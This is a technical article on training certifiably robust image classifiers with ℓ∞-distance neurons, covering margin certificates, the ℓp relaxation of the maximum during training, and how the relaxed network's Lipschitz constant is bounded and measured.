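# Smooth surrogates for max and min in training certifiably robust networks, and their effect on the Lipschitz constant

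## Certifying a network through its Lipschitz constant, and the role of max and min

An image classifier trained in the ordinary way can be highly accurate and still change its answer when someone alters every pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing a classifier against known attacks doesn't show that it will withstand new ones. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose answers come with a proof that they cannot change within a stated distance of the input.

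One way to obtain the guarantee is to build the network from operations that cannot magnify a disturbance, such as maxima, minima and one particular distance function. These operations are hard to train, because a maximum gives the training algorithm information about only one of its inputs. The usual remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth function during training, but most smooth functions can magnify a disturbance, by a factor of up to their Lipschitz constant.

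### The margin certificate

The ℓ∞ norm of a vector δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes each coordinate of the input by at most ε, and may change all coordinates at once. A common test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, sets ε = 8/255. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values of a colour channel.

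The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖∞

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Put differently, it is the largest factor by which f can magnify a change of its input. The constant depends on the norm, and here the norm is ℓ∞ unless the text names another.

A classifier computes one score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Its margin on an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a wrong answer has a negative margin. Suppose now that a perturbation moves the input by at most r in every coordinate. No score can move by more than Kr. At worst the correct score falls by Kr while a rival's rises by Kr, which closes the gap between them by 2Kr. The answer therefore survives whenever 2Kr is smaller than the margin, that is, for every perturbation of size

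r < margin / (2K).

The 2 in the denominator is specific to the ℓ∞ norm, and for Euclidean length it becomes √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks of this kind, gives the rule for all ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of x is (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which equals Euclidean length at p = 2 and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows.

If K = 1 and ε = 8/255, the margin must exceed 16/255, about 0.063. An image with a margin of 0.09 passes, and the proof covers every perturbation smaller than 0.045, or about 11.5/255. An image with a margin of 0.05 fails. If K were 10, the margin would have to exceed 160/255, about 0.63. When a network's constant grows, its margins must grow in proportion to keep the same certified radius.

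An image can fail the test even when no adversarial example exists, because its true safe radius may well be larger than margin/(2K). But the margin and the Lipschitz constant alone can't guarantee a larger radius. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that for some functions with constant K, a perturbation of exactly size margin/(2K) makes the two highest scores equal.

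Certifiably robust networks are evaluated by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify the same way under any perturbation of size ε. This is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are classified correctly and are stable, whether or not their stability has been proved. The definition requires correctness separately because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate establishes only stability. If a network misclassifies an image by a large margin, the wrong answer can still have a large certified radius.

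Certification takes one forward pass if the Lipschitz constant K is known. Ordinary feed-forward networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant, but training leaves it unknown, and computing the exact safe radius of a ReLU network (one whose activation function replaces negative values with zero) is NP-hard. An upper bound on the constant can always be found by multiplying the constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), includes a short proof that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For an ordinary network this product is usually far too large, and it grows quickly with depth. Six layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of 11.4. Because the bound stays at one if every layer has a constant of one, a common design choice is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz,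 meaning that its constant is at most one.

A global Lipschitz constant is in principle enough for certification, although some earlier work held that local constants, computed separately around each input, are needed. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that Lipschitz-based certification is complete over the class of all Lipschitz functions, meaning that for any decision boundary such a function can have, some function with the same boundary gives tight certificates. The difficulty is then finding an architecture that can represent that function.

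### The ℓ∞-distance neuron

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, proposed a neuron that does none of this. It outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input x and a weight vector w, plus a bias b:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

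With x = (0.2, 0.7), w = (0.5, 0.1) and b = 0, the coordinate distances are 0.3 and 0.6, and the neuron outputs 0.6. An ℓ∞-distance net stacks layers of these neurons. A smaller distance means a closer match, so the 2021 design negates the last layer's outputs to turn distances into scores.

The neuron has Lipschitz constant one by the triangle inequality. The distance from x′ to w is at most the distance from x to w plus the distance from x to x′, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the output cannot change by more than ‖x − x′‖∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer's change is the largest change among its neurons, so the layer also has constant one, however many neurons it holds. Composing such layers gives a network with constant one at any depth. The step from neuron to layer works only because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. In the ℓp norm with finite p, the changes of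 the separate neurons accumulate, and Zhang and colleagues note that a network of ℓp-distance neurons is not 1-Lipschitz even in the ℓp norm.

The neuron looks specialised, but a suitable choice of weights turns it into a plain maximum. Set every weight to −c and the bias to −c, with c large enough that every xᵢ + c is positive. The absolute values then have no effect, and

u(x) = maxᵢ (xᵢ + c) − c = maxᵢ xᵢ.

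If every weight is +c instead and the bias stays at −c, the output is maxᵢ (c − xᵢ) − c = −minᵢ xᵢ. For example, take x = (0.2, −0.3, 0.7) and c = 10. The distances to −10 are 10.2, 9.7 and 10.7, and subtracting 10 from the largest gives 0.7, the maximum of x. The distances to +10 are 9.8, 10.3 and 9.3, and the same subtraction gives 0.3, the negative of the minimum. If only some coordinates have the large weight, the maximum is taken over those alone, and if only one has it, that coordinate or its negative is copied to the next layer.

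Two layers are enough to compute any order statistic, that is, the k-th largest entry of a vector, including the maximum and the minimum. The k-th largest entry equals the maximum, over all groups of k coordinates, of the minimum within each group. The first layer computes the negated group minima, and the second takes the maximum of their negatives. For the median, the number of groups, and therefore the width of the first layer, grows exponentially with the dimension, but a deeper network that sorts step by step needs only polynomial size.

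The same device yields an entire classifier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, give the first layer one neuron per training example, with the example itself as the weight vector. The second layer then computes, for each class, the negated distance to the nearest example of that class. If examples of different classes always lie more than 2r apart, every training example has a margin above 2r, and the certified accuracy on the training set at ε = r is 100%. CIFAR-10 satisfies the condition with r = 0.106, more than three times 8/255. This proves only that such a network exists, since the construction memorises the training set and compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to classify new photographs. But it shows that when a trained ℓ∞-distance net reaches poor certified accuracy on its own training data, the architecture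 itself does not prevent a better result.

*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses the same 1-Lipschitz neuron in work on classifiers over general metric spaces.

### Why weighted sums are not enough

The more familiar way to build a 1-Lipschitz network keeps the linear layers and constrains their weights. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes alternating these constrained layers with any 1-Lipschitz activation function. In the ℓ∞ norm, the absolute values of each neuron's weights must sum to at most one, because changing every input by ε in the worst direction changes the weighted sum by ε times that total. Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the result a standard Lipschitz network when the activation acts on each value separately.

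To compute the logical OR of d inputs, each 0 or 1, such a neuron must change its output from 0 to 1 when any single input is switched on and the rest are 0. But its total weight is one, so at least one input has a weight of 1/d or less, and switching that input on changes the sum by at most 1/d. The maximum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1 whichever input is switched on, and its Lipschitz constant is still one.

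Adding layers does not help. Suppose we pair the all-zero input with each of the d inputs that have exactly one 1, and for each value in the network we add up how far it moves across the d pairs. Each input coordinate moves in exactly one pair, by 1, so its total is 1. If a neuron's absolute weights sum to at most 1, its total before activation is at most a weighted average of the totals in the previous layer, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase it. The largest total therefore never grows from layer to layer. At the output, each of the two class scores has a total of at most 1 over the d pairs, so in some pair the two scores together move by at most 2/d. Because the two inputs in that pair need opposite answers, their margins add up to at most 2/d, so one margin is at most 1/d and the certificate for that input cannot exceed 1/(2d).

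Some functions of d binary inputs, such as AND, OR, majority and parity, depend only on how many of the inputs are 1. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that for every non-constant function of this kind, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network, of any width or depth and with any 1-Lipschitz activation, reaches a certified radius above 1/(2d). For AND and OR, d + 1 examples are enough. Any two distinct binary vectors are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier built from distances and minima certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same data.

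A companion theorem shows that every standard Lipschitz network differs from any given order statistic by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input with entries between 0 and 1.

The failure begins at d = 2, where the ceiling on the radius is 1/4, half of what is attainable, and the error is at least 1/4. Both bounds are exact. For the maximum of two numbers, the function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4, and no standard Lipschitz network improves on it. For d = 3072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), the ceiling on the radius is 1/6144, or about 0.00016, which is about 1/193 of 8/255. The error is at least 0.4998, compared with 0.5 for a network that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2.

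The figure of 1/6144 applies to computing the OR of 3072 pixel values, which is a different task from classifying photographs, so it is not a ceiling for CIFAR-10 itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps to explain why standard Lipschitz networks do badly even on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have nearly all black or white pixels. That is plausible, but a worst case over datasets cannot establish it. The theorem also concerns only the radius that the margin certifies, which can be smaller than the true one. For example, an ordinary ReLU network can compute the OR with a decision boundary halfway between the classes. Scaling its weights down until they meet the constraint, and its biases to match, leaves every decision unchanged but shrinks the margins, so the network stays robust but its margins no longer certify that robustness.

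The theorems show that the limitation comes from the constrained weighted sum rather than the activation function. An earlier explanation blamed ReLU, which is flat for negative values, because a network that may not amplify anything cannot make up for the slope lost there. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) therefore replaced ReLU with 1-Lipschitz linear splines, which are piecewise linear functions with adjustable slopes. Splines with three linear pieces suffice for every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, but the case of several variables stayed open. The lower bound of 1/2 − 1/(2d) shows that they do not suffice in that case for the ℓ∞ norm. Since the proof assumes only that the activation's slope is at most one, changing the activation further within that limit would not help, and some operation that compares several values at once has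 to supplement or replace the weighted sum.

Max and min are natural candidates because they do not increase the Lipschitz constant. If two functions are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so are their element-wise maximum and minimum. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses this fact to show what a norm-constrained network can represent when it sorts values between its linear layers. Zhang and colleagues (2021) use maxima in a similar way for ℓ∞-distance nets. To approximate a 1-Lipschitz function g, they lay a fine grid over the domain and place at each grid point z a pyramid-shaped function, g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞, which peaks at z. Since g cannot fall faster than the pyramid does, every pyramid lies on or below g, and it is close to g near its own grid point. The maximum of all the pyramids therefore approximates g more closely as the grid gets finer. Taking the maximum keeps the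 Lipschitz constant at one, whereas adding the pieces together, as textbook approximation proofs do, would also add up their slopes. With this construction, ℓ∞-distance nets can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain using layers only two neurons wider than the input.

### A gradient with one non-zero entry

The property that makes the maximum expressive also makes it hard to train. Gradient-based training updates each weight using the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|, only the coordinate with the largest distance determines the output, so, ties aside, the derivative is +1 or −1 for that coordinate's weight and zero for all the others. The same holds for the derivatives with respect to the inputs, so the gradient passed back from a score reaches only one neuron in the layer below, which passes it to only one neuron in the layer below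 that.

The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues has six layers, 5120 neurons in each hidden layer and about 121 million weights. If the loss compares the correct class's score with the highest incorrect score, the gradient of each score reaches one weight per layer, so one image adjusts at most twelve weights, leaving normalisation aside. Even if each of the 50,000 training images adjusted different weights, a full pass through them would change at most 600,000, or about 0.5%. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues observed when they trained such networks directly from a random start. Fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch, and the optimisation easily got stuck at bad solutions. To address this, they trained with ℓp distances, whose gradients generally reach every weight.

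## Training with ℓp distances in place of the maximum

Zhang, Cai and colleagues describe the procedure in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021). When they trained the network directly, over 99% of the weights did not change in an epoch, both with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight. To fix this, they keep the layers and weights and change only how each neuron measures distance. For most of the training, every neuron outputs an ℓp distance with a finite p that increases as training proceeds. The last epochs train the exact ℓ∞ network.

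### The relaxed neuron and its gradient

Let z = x − w be the input minus the weight vector. The relaxed neuron outputs

uₚ(x) = ‖z‖ₚ + b = (Σᵢ |zᵢ|^p)^(1/p) + b.

The chain rule gives its gradient. Call the sum S, so that S = ‖z‖ₚ^p. The derivative of S with respect to zᵢ is p · |zᵢ|^(p−1) · sign(zᵢ), and the derivative of S^(1/p) with respect to S is (1/p) · S^(1/p − 1), which equals (1/p) · ‖z‖ₚ^(1−p). In the product the factors p and 1/p cancel, leaving

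∂uₚ/∂xᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · (|zᵢ| / ‖z‖ₚ)^(p−1).

The derivative with respect to the weight wᵢ has the same magnitude and the opposite sign. Every coordinate with a non-zero distance now has a non-zero derivative, whose size depends on how close that distance is to the largest one.

In the earlier example, with x = (0.2, 0.7) and w = (0.5, 0.1), the exact neuron outputs 0.6. At p = 8 the relaxed neuron outputs about 0.6003, and the derivatives with respect to the two weights have sizes 0.0078 and 0.997 instead of 0 and 1. The first weight can now move, but its derivative is small because its distance from its input is only half that of the second weight.

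Dividing a coordinate's derivative by that of the coordinate with the largest distance removes ‖z‖ₚ and leaves the ratio of the two distances raised to the power p − 1. The exponent makes this relative weight fall quickly as p grows:

| Distance as a share of the largest | p = 8 | p = 100 | p = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.932 | 0.370 | 0.00004 |
| 90% | 0.478 | 0.00003 | 0 |
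| 50% | 0.008 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |

The zeros come from 32-bit arithmetic, which is usual for training. For a coordinate whose distance is 90% of the largest, the exact relative weight at p = 1000 is 0.9⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The smallest positive number the format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this weight to zero. In practice, the gradient at p = 1000 is therefore sparse again, except where several coordinates are almost tied for the largest distance.

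A small p spreads the gradient widely but approximates the maximum badly. The ℓp distance over d coordinates lies between the largest coordinate distance and d^(1/p) times that distance, reaching the upper bound when all the coordinate distances are equal. For the 5120 inputs of a hidden layer, the factor d^(1/p) is about 72 at p = 2, 2.9 at p = 8 and 1.009 at p = 1000. A relaxed layer can magnify an ℓ∞ perturbation by up to the same factor, so the network is no longer 1-Lipschitz while p is finite.

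### Computing large powers

Computing the ℓp distance directly from its definition fails in 32-bit arithmetic long before p = 1000. The largest number this format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a distance of 10, which the initialisation described below deliberately produces, already overflows when raised to the power p = 39. At p = 1000, any distance above roughly 1.09 overflows and any distance below roughly 0.90 becomes zero, so the direct sum is usable only if the largest distance lies between these two values.

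The solution is to divide by the largest distance first. With m = maxᵢ |zᵢ|,

‖z‖ₚ = m · (Σᵢ (|zᵢ| / m)^p)^(1/p).

Each ratio is at most 1, and at least one ratio equals 1, so the sum lies between 1 and d. Small terms may still round to zero, but they are too small to affect the distance. The same division keeps the gradient formula from overflowing, but the derivatives of coordinates far below the maximum still round to zero because they are smaller than the format can represent.

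*L inf dist net v2*, the code released with the second paper on these networks, uses different parallel algorithms for small integer p (such as 8), general floating-point p, and infinite p. Separate routines can save a lot of time because an eighth power takes only three squarings and infinite p requires only comparisons, while fractional p requires a general power function.

### Raising p

Training begins with p = 8. After some epochs, p grows exponentially, increasing slightly at every iteration until it reaches 1000. Then p is set to infinity for the last epochs. Zhang and colleagues reused this schedule in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, where the three phases last 100, 1150 and 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, and 25, 375 and 50 epochs on MNIST.

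With exponential growth, p doubles at a fixed interval, about every 165 epochs in the CIFAR-10 schedule. This suits the way the gradient concentrates on the largest distances as p grows. A coordinate has half the gradient weight of the leading coordinate when its distance is about 90.6% of the largest at p = 8, and 99.93% at p = 1000. The gap between the two distances is roughly 0.69/(p − 1) of the largest, so each doubling of p about halves it. A linear rise from 8 to 1000 would pass p = 100 after 9% of the phase, and the gradient would already be concentrated for the remainder. The exponential rise passes p = 100 a little after the halfway point.

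The exponent p can be raised considerably faster with little loss of certified accuracy. In the follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues also tried a middle phase of 650 epochs, for a total of 800, the same as in the original procedure. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 39.61%, compared with 40.06% for the full 1300 epochs. Both runs used the loss function introduced in that paper, so the small difference is only weak evidence about the schedule under the original hinge loss.

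The final phase is necessary because the certificate with K = 1 applies only to the exact network. At p = 1000, one hidden layer's distances can still exceed the true maxima by up to 0.9%, and six layers compound the error. Training at p = ∞ adjusts the weights to the outputs the finished network will produce. In these epochs each neuron again passes its gradient to a single input, but by then the weights need only small corrections.

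### Keeping the signal centred

Distances are never negative, so without a bias a neuron's output is never negative. If a neuron has 5120 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and receives an input of zeros, its output is the largest absolute value of the weights, about 3.9 on average. The next layer receives inputs near 3.9 and adds a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues note that the scale of the outputs therefore grows linearly from layer to layer. Once all inputs lie well above all weights, the absolute value in |xᵢ − wᵢ| has no effect, and each neuron takes the maximum of xᵢ − wᵢ.

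Ordinary networks control such drift with batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The division would invalidate the certificate because it can raise the layer's Lipschitz constant. If a neuron's standard deviation were 0.2, dividing by it would multiply every change in the neuron's output by five, and the layer's constant could rise to five. Zhang and colleagues keep only the subtraction, a method known as mean-shift normalisation. After training, a running average collected from the batches replaces the batch mean. This average is fixed, so it acts as a bias and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

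Subtracting the mean also removes a large offset that the initialisation introduces. Random weights made deep ℓ∞-distance nets harder to train than shallow ones, so Zhang and colleagues used an identity-map initialisation, which makes each hidden layer roughly copy its input at the start of training. Neuron j receives a weight of −10 for input j and random normal weights for the other inputs. If input j is 0.5, its distance to −10 is 10.5, while the other distances rarely exceed 5 or 6. The exact neuron outputs 10.5, mean-shift normalisation subtracts about 10, and the next layer receives a value close to 0.5. At p = 8 the other coordinates also contribute, but each adds little. For example, a distance of 4 has a relative weight of 0.4⁷, or 0.0016, compared with a distance of 10.

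A deep network with these weights initially computes nearly the same function as a shallow one, and training can then move individual layers away from copying their inputs where that lowers the loss. Residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, get a similar effect by adding each block's input to its output. The networks here can't use that addition in its usual form, because the sum of two 1-Lipschitz functions can have a Lipschitz constant of two.

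### Weight decay that follows the norm

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training to discourage overfitting. The usual form adds a multiple of the squared Euclidean length of the weights to the loss, so every weight shrinks in proportion to its size. Zhang and colleagues found that this form made ℓ∞-distance nets worse, and they suspected a mismatch between the Euclidean norm and the norm in the neurons. They replaced it with a penalty on the squared ℓp norm of each weight vector, using the current value of p. The gradient of ½‖w‖ₚ² with respect to wᵢ is

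(|wᵢ| / ‖w‖ₚ)^(p−2) · wᵢ.

At p = 2 the bracketed term drops out and the formula gives ordinary weight decay. If a vector contains weights of 1 and 10, ordinary decay shrinks the smaller weight at one tenth the rate of the larger, but at p = 8 that ratio falls to one ten-millionth.

Ordinary weight decay is a poor match for ℓp distances because it acts on every weight at every step, including weights whose distances are far from the largest and which therefore receive almost no gradient from the data. As p grows, the data gradient would no longer counteract the decay on those weights. The ℓp version of decay becomes weak for most weights, much as the data gradient does, and concentrates on the largest weights.

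### Adjusting Adam to fading gradients

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by

learning rate · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the perturbation size. If a gradient stays steady, m and √v have the same magnitude, and the step is close to the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. A coordinate with a relative weight of 0.48 can therefore move as fast as the leading one. This makes Adam a good match for the ℓp relaxation, which yields gradients that are tiny but not zero. Once the gradient itself has rounded to zero, Adam has nothing to enlarge.

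Adam stops compensating for small gradients below a floor set by the constant ε. At p = 200, the derivative of a coordinate at 90% of the largest distance is at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of that size produces a step of only 7% of the learning rate. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the value that Zhang and colleagues chose, the step is 89%. In the follow-up paper, they explain that a larger ε dominates the denominator at high p and severely weakens the updates. Lowering ε further to 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹² gave almost identical results. The gradient formula suggests that this is because the gradient for the coordinate in this example falls by a factor of ten each time p rises by about 22, so reducing ε by another factor of ten keeps the weight moving only slightly longer.

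The other change lowers β₂, which controls how heavily Adam weights past squared gradients, from the default of 0.999 to 0.99. This shortens the average from roughly the last 1000 updates to roughly the last 100. With batches of 512 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 98 updates, so the average covers about one epoch instead of about ten.

Gradients can shrink considerably over ten epochs while p is rising. From p = 200, in the 1300-epoch schedule, the derivative of a coordinate at 90% of the largest distance falls by about 8% over one epoch and by about 60% over ten. Averaging over a long period keeps the older, larger gradients in v, which makes the steps too small. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that the function changes as p rises, so old gradients lose their meaning and can even harm the training. They report that β₂ = 0.98 and β₂ = 0.995 also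 work, with certified accuracy reaching 39.5%, but that 0.999 is too large.

### What the ablation found

The 2021 paper includes an ablation on CIFAR-10, in which the system was trained with some of its components removed to measure what each one contributes. The components tested were the ℓp relaxation, the identity-map initialisation and the ℓp weight decay. The relaxation was crucial, and the other two improved certified accuracy further.

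The case for weight decay has since become weaker. The follow-up paper kept the relaxation, mean-shift normalisation, identity-map initialisation and Adam settings, but dropped both ℓp weight decay and the gradual increase of the perturbation size during training. Its networks had the same architecture and reached higher certified accuracy, so good results are possible without weight decay. Because the loss function also changed, the comparison doesn't show whether weight decay had become useless or whether the new loss outweighed a small disadvantage from dropping it.

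The relaxation has stronger support, but the ablation compared it only with direct training on the exact maximum, so it doesn't show whether the ℓp norm is better than other smooth replacements or whether smoothness is needed. For SortNet, a later generalisation of the ℓ∞-distance net, Zhang and colleagues trained with an exact maximum over a random subset of each neuron's inputs. Each neuron still passes its gradient to a single input, but because the subset keeps changing, inputs that are never the largest in the full set also receive updates.

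## Calculating and measuring the Lipschitz constant of the relaxed network

The most the relaxed network can amplify an ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on p and the number and widths of its layers, so it is easy to calculate. How much a particular network amplifies perturbations of real images also depends on its weights, so it has to be measured.

### The bound for one layer

For a differentiable function of d inputs, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives at any input point. A small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the output most when it moves every input by the full ε, upwards where the derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. The change is then ε times the sum at that point. Luo and colleagues give the corresponding rule for Euclidean length, which replaces the sum with the Euclidean length of the gradient.

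The derivatives of the relaxed neuron have sizes (|zᵢ| / ‖z‖ₚ)^(p−1), where z = x − w. Write rᵢ for the ratio |zᵢ| / ‖z‖ₚ. By the definition of the ℓp norm, the p-th powers of these ratios add up to 1. The derivatives are their (p−1)-th powers, which satisfy

1 ≤ Σᵢ rᵢ^(p−1) ≤ d^(1/p).

The lower limit holds because no ratio exceeds 1, so reducing the exponent from p to p − 1 cannot make any term smaller. The sum equals 1 only if a single coordinate accounts for the whole distance. The upper limit comes from Hölder's inequality:

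Σᵢ 1 · rᵢ^(p−1) ≤ (Σᵢ 1^p)^(1/p) · (Σᵢ rᵢ^p)^((p−1)/p) = d^(1/p).

The sum reaches the upper limit when all coordinate distances are equal. Each ratio is then d^(−1/p), so the d terms, each equal to d^(−(p−1)/p), add up to d^(1/p).

The triangle inequality gives the same upper bound without calculus. If the input changes from x to x′, its ℓp distance to w changes by at most ‖x − x′‖ₚ, which is at most d^(1/p) ‖x − x′‖∞, where d is the number of inputs to each neuron. As in the exact network, a whole layer has the same constant as its neurons. The number of neurons in a layer therefore affects only the constant of the next layer, which receives their outputs.

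### Multiplying over the layers

The constants of successive layers multiply. For L layers of equal input width d, the bound is d^(L/p), which is how Zhang and colleagues state it in the follow-up paper. In their CIFAR-10 network the first layer reads 3072 pixel values and the other five layers read 5120 values each. At p = 8 this gives

3072^(1/8) × 5120^(5/8) ≈ 2.73 × 208 ≈ 568,

which is the figure in the paper. Putting 5120 in for all six layers would give about 605.

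With the widths fixed, the bound is e^(50.7/p), where 50.7 is the sum of the natural logarithms of the six input widths. Doubling p therefore reduces the bound to its square root. The table gives the bound over the 1300-epoch schedule.

| p | Bound for one hidden layer | Bound for the network | Epoch at which p reaches this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.91 | 568 | 1 to 100 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 24 | 265 |
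| 32 | 1.31 | 4.9 | 430 |
| 64 | 1.14 | 2.2 | 595 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 1.7 | 702 |
| 1000 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1250 |

The bound falls mostly early in the rise of p, but it stays above 2 until p reaches about 73, near epoch 630. In the original 800-epoch schedule, p reaches this value at about epoch 400. So for roughly half of the training, the network may amplify a perturbation by a factor of more than two. Certifying an image at ε = 8/255 with this bound would require a margin of about 36 for the relaxed network at p = 8, compared with 0.063 for the exact network.

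Depth contributes more to the bound than width does. Halving the width of every hidden layer to 2560 lowers the bound from 568 to about 370, while removing one hidden layer lowers it to about 195. The five-layer MNIST network, whose first layer takes 784 pixels as input, has a bound of about 165 at p = 8.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, so d is the patch area times the number of channels. Zhang and colleagues also tried a convolutional network in the original paper, with six distance layers below an ordinary two-layer network. The first distance layer has an input width of 27 (3 × 3 pixels in three colours), and the next four have widths of 1152 or 2304. The sixth is fully connected, and its input width is 65,536 if the feature maps are 16 × 16 with 256 channels, an assumption that fits the published operation count. The bound for the six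 distance layers is then about 244 at p = 8. This is less than half the fully connected network's bound of 568, even though the sixth layer's input is more than twelve times as wide as any in that network.

Starting at a higher p would avoid the largest constants; p = 16 would cut the initial bound from 568 to 24. But it would also concentrate the gradient, reducing the relative weight of a coordinate at 90% of the largest distance from 0.48 to 0.21.

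The bound is exact over unrestricted inputs, whatever the weights are. Suppose every pixel has the same very large value t. The weights are negligible compared with t, so all 3072 distances in each first-layer neuron are nearly equal, and at p = 8 each neuron outputs roughly 2.73t. The second layer then also receives nearly equal inputs, and the pattern continues up to the scores. Adding a small amount to every pixel therefore changes each score by nearly 568 times that amount.

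Real pixel values lie in a narrow range, so images of this kind do not occur. All ten scores also move together in this example, so the margin barely changes. Amplification near real images could therefore be much smaller than the constant of 568, and changes in the margin could be even smaller.

### Which neurons amplify most

Near real images, the amplification depends on how similar the coordinate distances inside each neuron are. A neuron that acts as a maximum has the same large constant in all its weights, so its distances are almost equal and its amplification is close to the worst case. In the earlier example of a three-input maximum, with distances of 10.2, 9.7 and 10.7, the derivatives at p = 8 are 0.37, 0.26 and 0.51. Their sum is 1.141, just below the upper limit for three inputs of 3^(1/8), or 1.147. Raising all three inputs by 0.01 raises the relaxed output by 0.0114, while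 the true maximum rises by 0.01.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. If 5120 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and all weights are −10, the derivatives add up to 2.88 at p = 8, against an upper limit of 2.91. If all six layers consisted of such neurons, with inputs equally close together relative to the constant, the network would reach more than 90% of the bound of 568. Brightening every pixel by the same amount would be a worst-case perturbation, since all derivatives within a layer of such a network have the same sign.

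A neuron that copies one of its inputs is near the low end of the range. Under identity-map initialisation, when the inputs are close to zero, the distance for the copied input is about 10 and nearly all the others are below 4. At p = 8 the derivatives then sum to about 1.015, so the relaxed neuron is almost 1-Lipschitz around such inputs.

Zhang and colleagues apply identity-map initialisation only to layers with equal input and output widths, which in the CIFAR-10 network are the four middle layers. The first and last layers keep purely random weights, and a neuron's derivatives typically add up to about 1.8 in the first layer and 1.9 in the last. Multiplying the typical sums of all six layers gives about 3.6. This estimate is rough, because some neurons in each layer exceed the typical sum, but it suggests that a freshly initialised network amplifies perturbations of ordinary images far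 less than the bound of 568 allows.

If so, a much larger constant near real images has to develop during training, which is plausible. The proof that ℓ∞-distance nets can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function relies on neurons that copy a value and neurons that take a maximum. The relaxation leaves the copying neurons nearly intact but turns the maximum neurons into strong amplifiers. The maximum gives these networks their advantage over constrained weighted sums, so a network that learns to use this advantage would tend to acquire a larger constant while p is small.

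### Measuring the constant by attack

In the follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues checked how close trained networks come to the bound. They trained the CIFAR-10 network once with the original hinge loss and once with their new loss. After training, they set p back to 8 without changing the parameters and searched for perturbations that changed the scores as much as possible. For each test image x and each class j, they maximised

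|gⱼ(x + δ) − gⱼ(x)| / ε

over perturbations δ of size at most ε = 1/255, where gⱼ is the score of class j. The search used projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard attack that repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the objective and brings back any pixel that has left the permitted range. It ran for 20 steps of ε/4, enough to take a pixel from one end of its range to the other two and a half times.

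The network trained with the hinge loss had an average local constant of 123.5 over the test images and a maximum of 168.4. With the new loss, the average was 121.5 and the maximum 183.4, so changing the loss made little difference to the constant at p = 8. The high averages also show that strong amplification is common around ordinary photographs, even without the extreme inputs that make the bound exact.

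Zhang and colleagues describe the average as close to the theoretical upper bound. That is generous in absolute terms, since the measured values are about a fifth to a third of the bound of 568. The gap per layer is much smaller. Six layers would produce 123.5 with a constant of 2.23 each and 568 with a constant of 2.88 each, so each layer reaches on average about 78% of its bound. The difference also looks modest on the training schedule, since the bound itself falls to 123.5 when p reaches about 10.5, some 65 epochs after p starts to rise.

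All four figures are lower bounds on the true constants, because PGD finds good perturbations but not necessarily the best ones, and the search covered only small neighbourhoods of the test images. If an attack reaches 123.5, the constant is at least 123.5 but could be larger by an unknown amount. These lower bounds cannot be used to certify an image, because the certificate needs an upper bound.

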